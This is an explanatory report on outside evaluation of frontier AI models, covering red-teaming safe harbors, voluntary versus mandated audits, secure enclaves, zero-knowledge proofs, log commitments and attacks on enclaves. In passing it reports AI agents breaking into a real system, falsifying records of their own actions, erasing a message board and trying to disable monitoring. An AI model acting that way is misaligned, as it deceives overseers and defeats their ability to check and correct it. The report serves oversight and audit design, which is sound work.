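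Many researchers are never invited to test models and instead test public products on their own. Their problem is closer to that of the New York University team whose accounts Facebook disabled. AI companies' terms of service often forbid trying to get around safeguards, which safety researchers have to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise on suspensions matters because a suspension can end a project immediately, at no legal expense to the company.

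Companies worry that people who misuse a model will call themselves researchers. Under the proposal, protection would depend on conduct, and a trusted third party such as a university could review applicants in advance so that the company would not choose its own critics.

The EU code contains a version of this protection. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model after release or publishing what they find. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases. As written, these terms are better than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information. However, they give nobody a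 right to access a model before its release.

In the United States, researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing technical locks. The Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, largely because the obstacles the researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

### Compulsion or invitation

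Supporters of voluntary arrangements can point to the access they have produced. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, while researchers who applied for non-public platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act had received none after almost eleven months. Companies and evaluators can also change an agreement as soon as it proves inadequate. Auditors under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, have to keep using a formula that misses large disparities among the top-scoring applicants. Fixing methods in law could be a bigger problem for frontier models, because methods for testing them are changing much faster than methods for measuring bias in hiring.

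One argument for mandates is that companies can decline voluntary evaluation, so a voluntary system collects most of its evidence from developers willing to be examined. A company can also withdraw when the evidence turns bad. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but the comparison is weak on the most important point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

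Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but accountants' independence rules would also cover personal relationships. A mandate alone would not fix this, because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another.

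METR has accepted weak terms mainly because strict ones might deter companies from inviting outsiders at all. For example, suppose an evaluator finds 30% of the serious problems at each company under weak terms, and every company takes part. Under strict terms she finds 80%, but only a third of companies agree. If problems are spread evenly across companies, she finds 30% of the industry's problems under weak terms and about 27% under strict ones. The advantage of weak terms would be larger if the companies with the most to hide were the first to refuse strict ones.

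If the law obliges every company to take part on strict terms, none can leave and she finds 80%. Compulsion would do worse than the mild invitation only if companies became so uncooperative that she found less than 30%. That could happen, because a company facing a fine would have its lawyers review every answer, and its staff might volunteer less than OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators with legal powers would therefore need a better idea of what to ask for.

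If a law requires a company to hire an auditor but lets it choose which one, auditors still have a reason to avoid harsh reports. The company can replace an auditor who writes one, and other auditors will notice. The Accord has this weakness, and the EU code only partly avoids it by requiring evaluators to be qualified and independent. Under Article 92, the Commission picks the experts, so a company that disliked their report could not keep them from getting the next assignment.

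Requiring an intrusive outside investigation of every incident a company discovers could also discourage the company from looking for incidents. While collecting transcripts for an inquiry it had agreed to, Anthropic found its fourth case of a model breaking into a real system. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but a company cannot report incidents it has not found. A mandate for outside investigations would therefore also have to cover the search for incidents, for example by letting the outside evaluator run her own queries on the company's logs.

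## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A developer often won't give an evaluator a model's parameters, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. The evaluator often wants to keep her test questions private too, since the developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If she sends them through an API, the developer receives them in plain text, and she has to trust its promise not to keep them.

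Two technologies reduce how much evaluators and AI companies have to trust each other. A secure enclave runs agreed code on both sides' secrets without revealing either side's secrets to the other. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly on data it keeps private.

### An enclave evaluation, step by step

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 unpublished questions asking for help with biological weapons, and a developer has a model it won't release. They want to know how many of the questions the model answers harmfully. Under the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) set out in *Double Blind Evals*, they would do the following:

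1. They agree on code that puts the questions to the model, grades the answers, outputs the count and deletes everything else. Each side can write its part using a mock version of the other's material.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. Its processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that the cloud company's software can't read. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but gets no other special power.
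3. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The processor signs the hashes with a secret key built into the chip, and this signed statement is called an attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the code it approved. Each also sends a random number that has to appear in the statement, so nobody can reuse an old one.
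5. If everything matches, the developer sends its parameters and the evaluator sends her questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
6. The code runs, the count comes out, and the machine shuts down.

If the count is 37, both sides learn that number and almost nothing else. A count from 0 to 1,000 carries at most log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits of information, so even a program designed to leak data could reveal very little through it. Releasing all 1,000 answers would give the evaluator much more information but would also expose more of the developer's secrets.

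A hash is only useful to someone who knows which code it represents. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, the evaluator can build it herself and compare hashes. Companies may want to hide some of their code, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact sensitive parts. The enclave confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

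### The pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of work, has run several pilots. In 2023 it worked with the video site Dailymotion under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online, and had similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), the Dailymotion pilot showed that outside researchers could study data on video impressions without seeing it. Secure environments under the EU's Digital Services Act do let researchers see the data.

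OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. In place of each side's secrets, the test used public material: GPT-2, an old and very small language model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI, in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving the code.

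In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's pilot, the first test with real secrets. Two outside bodies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers to their questions. The technical report gives no scores, so it shows that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

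The protection was also weaker than it appears from the six steps. Google's software for running the model included proprietary parts, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code that it could not fully inspect. Outsiders also could not reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the company being evaluated. The arrangement still protects well against questions leaking by accident from a log into training data, which contracts alone can't rule out, but it gives AVERI less assurance against deliberate cheating by Google.

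Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fits on one chip, but the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many machines. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many machines as their next step. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that in a large cluster, the timing of traffic between chips could itself reveal information about the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The company computes a function F(x, w), where x is public and w is secret, and publishes the result with a proof. Anyone can check that the result is correct without learning w.

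To make the proof, the company writes the whole calculation as a grid of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. For example, to prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, it shows that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For a = 7 and c = 2, the left side is 16, so b = 4 and r = 0. A company that claimed b = 5 would need r = −4, which would break the rule. The company then encodes the grid as polynomials, commits to them so that it can't change them later, and reveals their values at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail the check if the points come from a large enough range.

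*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applied this to audits in two stages. First, the company publishes commitments to its training data and to the finished model's parameters, along with a proof that training on those data produced those parameters. A commitment is a value, such as a hash of the data mixed with a random number, that ties the company to specific data without revealing them. Second, an auditor can send any function of the data and parameters, and the company returns the result with a proof.

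Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The models were a small film recommender and image classifiers small enough to run on a phone. Simplifying the arithmetic lowered their accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

The cheapest audit checked whether the recommender ranked an item lower than its own scores implied, which could be a sign of censorship. It cost $0.42 with 600 random comparisons and $10.59 with 14,979. These sample sizes follow from a standard bound,

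n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ the chance of exceeding it. With δ at 10%, a margin of 5 percentage points needs 600 comparisons and a margin of 1 point needs 14,979. Checking 1,020 flower photographs for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit retrained the recommender to see how different inputs would have changed its recommendations, and cost $8,456.

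Proofs about language models have since become much faster, although most cover the model's replies and not its training. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduces one such system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve and the older zkLLM. The zkLLM time in the table comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Are the parameters hidden? |
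|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

Proving a model's output with Sable costs about 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. Proving 1,000 test conversations of that length would take one GPU 26 hours and cost about $64, which most auditors could afford.

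Both newer systems have gaps, however. Sable would leak a closed model's parameters after roughly 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it for open models. Its proofs also cover only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company would have to serve that version to its customers for the proofs to apply to the replies they receive. FlashProve hides the parameters, but by default each proof checks a single token. It doesn't check the random sampling that chatbots normally use, and it doesn't detect when someone has cut a reply short.

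In all these systems, the developer runs the computation, so it sees the evaluator's questions. Zero-knowledge proofs are useful for questions about the developer's own data, but they don't keep a test set secret from the developer.

### Correct calculations on selected data

Neither technology prevents selective disclosure. The invented company whose keyword search missed most of its covert incidents could load the search results into an enclave, run code the evaluator had approved, and publish an attested finding that 18% of incidents were covert. It could also publish a zero-knowledge proof of that figure. The attestation and the proof would both be valid, even though the real share was 50%. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor needs separate evidence that the inputs are valid.

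An evaluator who supplies her own questions knows that the test set is complete, but the developer still supplies the model. Google itself sent the parameters into the enclave, and the technical report describes no step to verify that they match the model Google's customers use.

Proofs of training are a partial exception. If a company proves that a committed dataset produced its model, it can't have left an embarrassing training document out of the commitment, because the proof would then fail. None of the evaluators in the hiring, platform or frontier cases had such a strong check on completeness. However, the proof covers only training data, and someone could still have tampered with that data before training.

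Proof of training is also hard to scale. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is far more complex than producing a reply, runs for a long time and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient proof of training for large language models.

### Commitments and samples drawn by the auditor

A company could close much of the gap by committing to its records as it creates them, before anyone knows what an auditor will ask. Suppose it runs a million agent sessions a day. It hashes each session as it ends, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. It publishes the root every day.

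Months later, an auditor draws 300 session numbers at random. For each one, the company has to produce the session and about 20 hashes that link it to the published root. This gives her a 95% chance of detecting tampering if the company has deleted or altered 1% of the sessions, but only a 26% chance if the share is 0.1%. By the rule of three, she would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of detecting tampering with 0.1% of the sessions. She has to draw the numbers after the company publishes the root, using randomness that the company could not predict. Otherwise, the company could limit its tampering to sessions it knew she would not check.

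An enclave lets an auditor search every committed session instead of a sample. The agreed code can recalculate the root from all the sessions the company supplies and stop if the result doesn't match the published root. The auditor can also keep her search terms secret, a protection that regulators in Japan lacked when they searched Meta's adverts for scams.

A commitment fixes only what the company recorded. In the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, and a hash of a false record is still valid. OpenAI had also erased one of the agents' message boards. A published root would have shown that data were missing but could not have recovered them. If a company never logs some sessions, the root will still match the incomplete log.

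To detect that, the auditor needs traces that someone else holds. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes giving each user a signed statement that links her prompt, the reply, the model and the model's audit result. The paper suggests that users could show these statements to a regulator as evidence of a bad audit. An auditor could also use them to check whether the company's records contain those conversations, much as the Hugging Face investigators matched messages to transcripts.

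### Attesting the deployed model

The same proposal would let users check that the company is serving them the audited model. After an audit inside an enclave, the hash of the model and its score go into a public log. The company then serves the model from another enclave, which hashes the model the company loads and does not run it unless the hash matches the one in the log. A user can check the attestation before sending anything. Without such a system, outsiders have to rely on statistical comparisons of the model's replies.

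Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon enclaves that had no GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the enclave's own overhead. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown of an enclave with an H100 GPU at less than 5%.

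The audited model also had to be compressed to fit in memory. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The protocol lets a company audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the full one. The attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a safety result for one may not hold for the other. System prompts and safety filters also affect behavior, so the enclave would have to measure them along with the model.

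According to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, some small companies already serve models from enclaves to protect customers' privacy, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing this. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a cryptographic alternative in which a company would publish a commitment that fixes a production model's parameters, so that later proofs all refer to the same model. The company would have to store about 32 bytes of extra data per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

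### Attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest enclaves. The attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and its slot and control the core of the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and says it takes three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it can extract the secret attestation-signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. With those keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI software outside any enclave. Two attacks published weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD issued advisories about TEE.fail.

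Someone with a stolen key could read an evaluator's questions and forge a statement about which code ran. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer has if it owns the machine, as Google did in its pilot. Using a different company's cloud, as Anthropic and the UK institute did in 2024, removes that conflict of interest, but the developer then has to send its parameters to machines that another company could tamper with.

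Attackers have gotten around enclaves without special hardware. Miller describes two breaches at companies that serve models from enclaves. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code in November 2026 by exploiting flaws in the company's own software and in an open-source program inside the enclave. In such a case, the attestation correctly identifies the code even though the code has flaws.

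Making code public doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find its flaws before an attacker does. A company that reviewed NEAR AI's software had pointed out months earlier that a control route had no password, but it missed the two other weaknesses that the attacker needed. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed a flaw in the encryption used by another provider, Venice.

### Enclaves and work on site

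METR's assessment of Anthropic and the investigation of the Hugging Face incident used a simpler method, in which the evaluators worked at the developer's offices. This method suits open-ended questions much better. The Hugging Face investigators could not have written code in advance to look for falsified records, because they did not yet know any existed. They read records, questioned staff and changed their searches as they learned more.

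In an enclave, the developer has to approve the code for each new query. At 28 minutes per query, as in the 2024 pilot, 100 queries would take about 47 hours, or roughly the six working days the investigators had on site. Approvals would get faster with practice, and the two sides could approve a whole type of query at once. But returning transcripts for a person to read removes most of the secrecy that made the enclave worthwhile.

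On-site evaluation has weaknesses that an enclave can reduce. The developer can watch what evaluators search for, and evaluators have to trust that its systems show them the real data. The developer can also redact an inconvenient result after seeing it, as Anthropic could with METR's findings. In an enclave, both sides agree on the output and who will receive it before the code runs. The developer can still refuse a query, but it can't base the refusal on the answer unless it has already run the query privately.

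On-site evaluation and secure enclaves could be used together. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside companies verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one in 10,000 of its agents' sessions involves an attempt to disable monitoring. On-site evaluators could learn what such attempts look like in the logs and which systems record them. They could then write a classifier and run it in an enclave on every committed session, releasing only the count.
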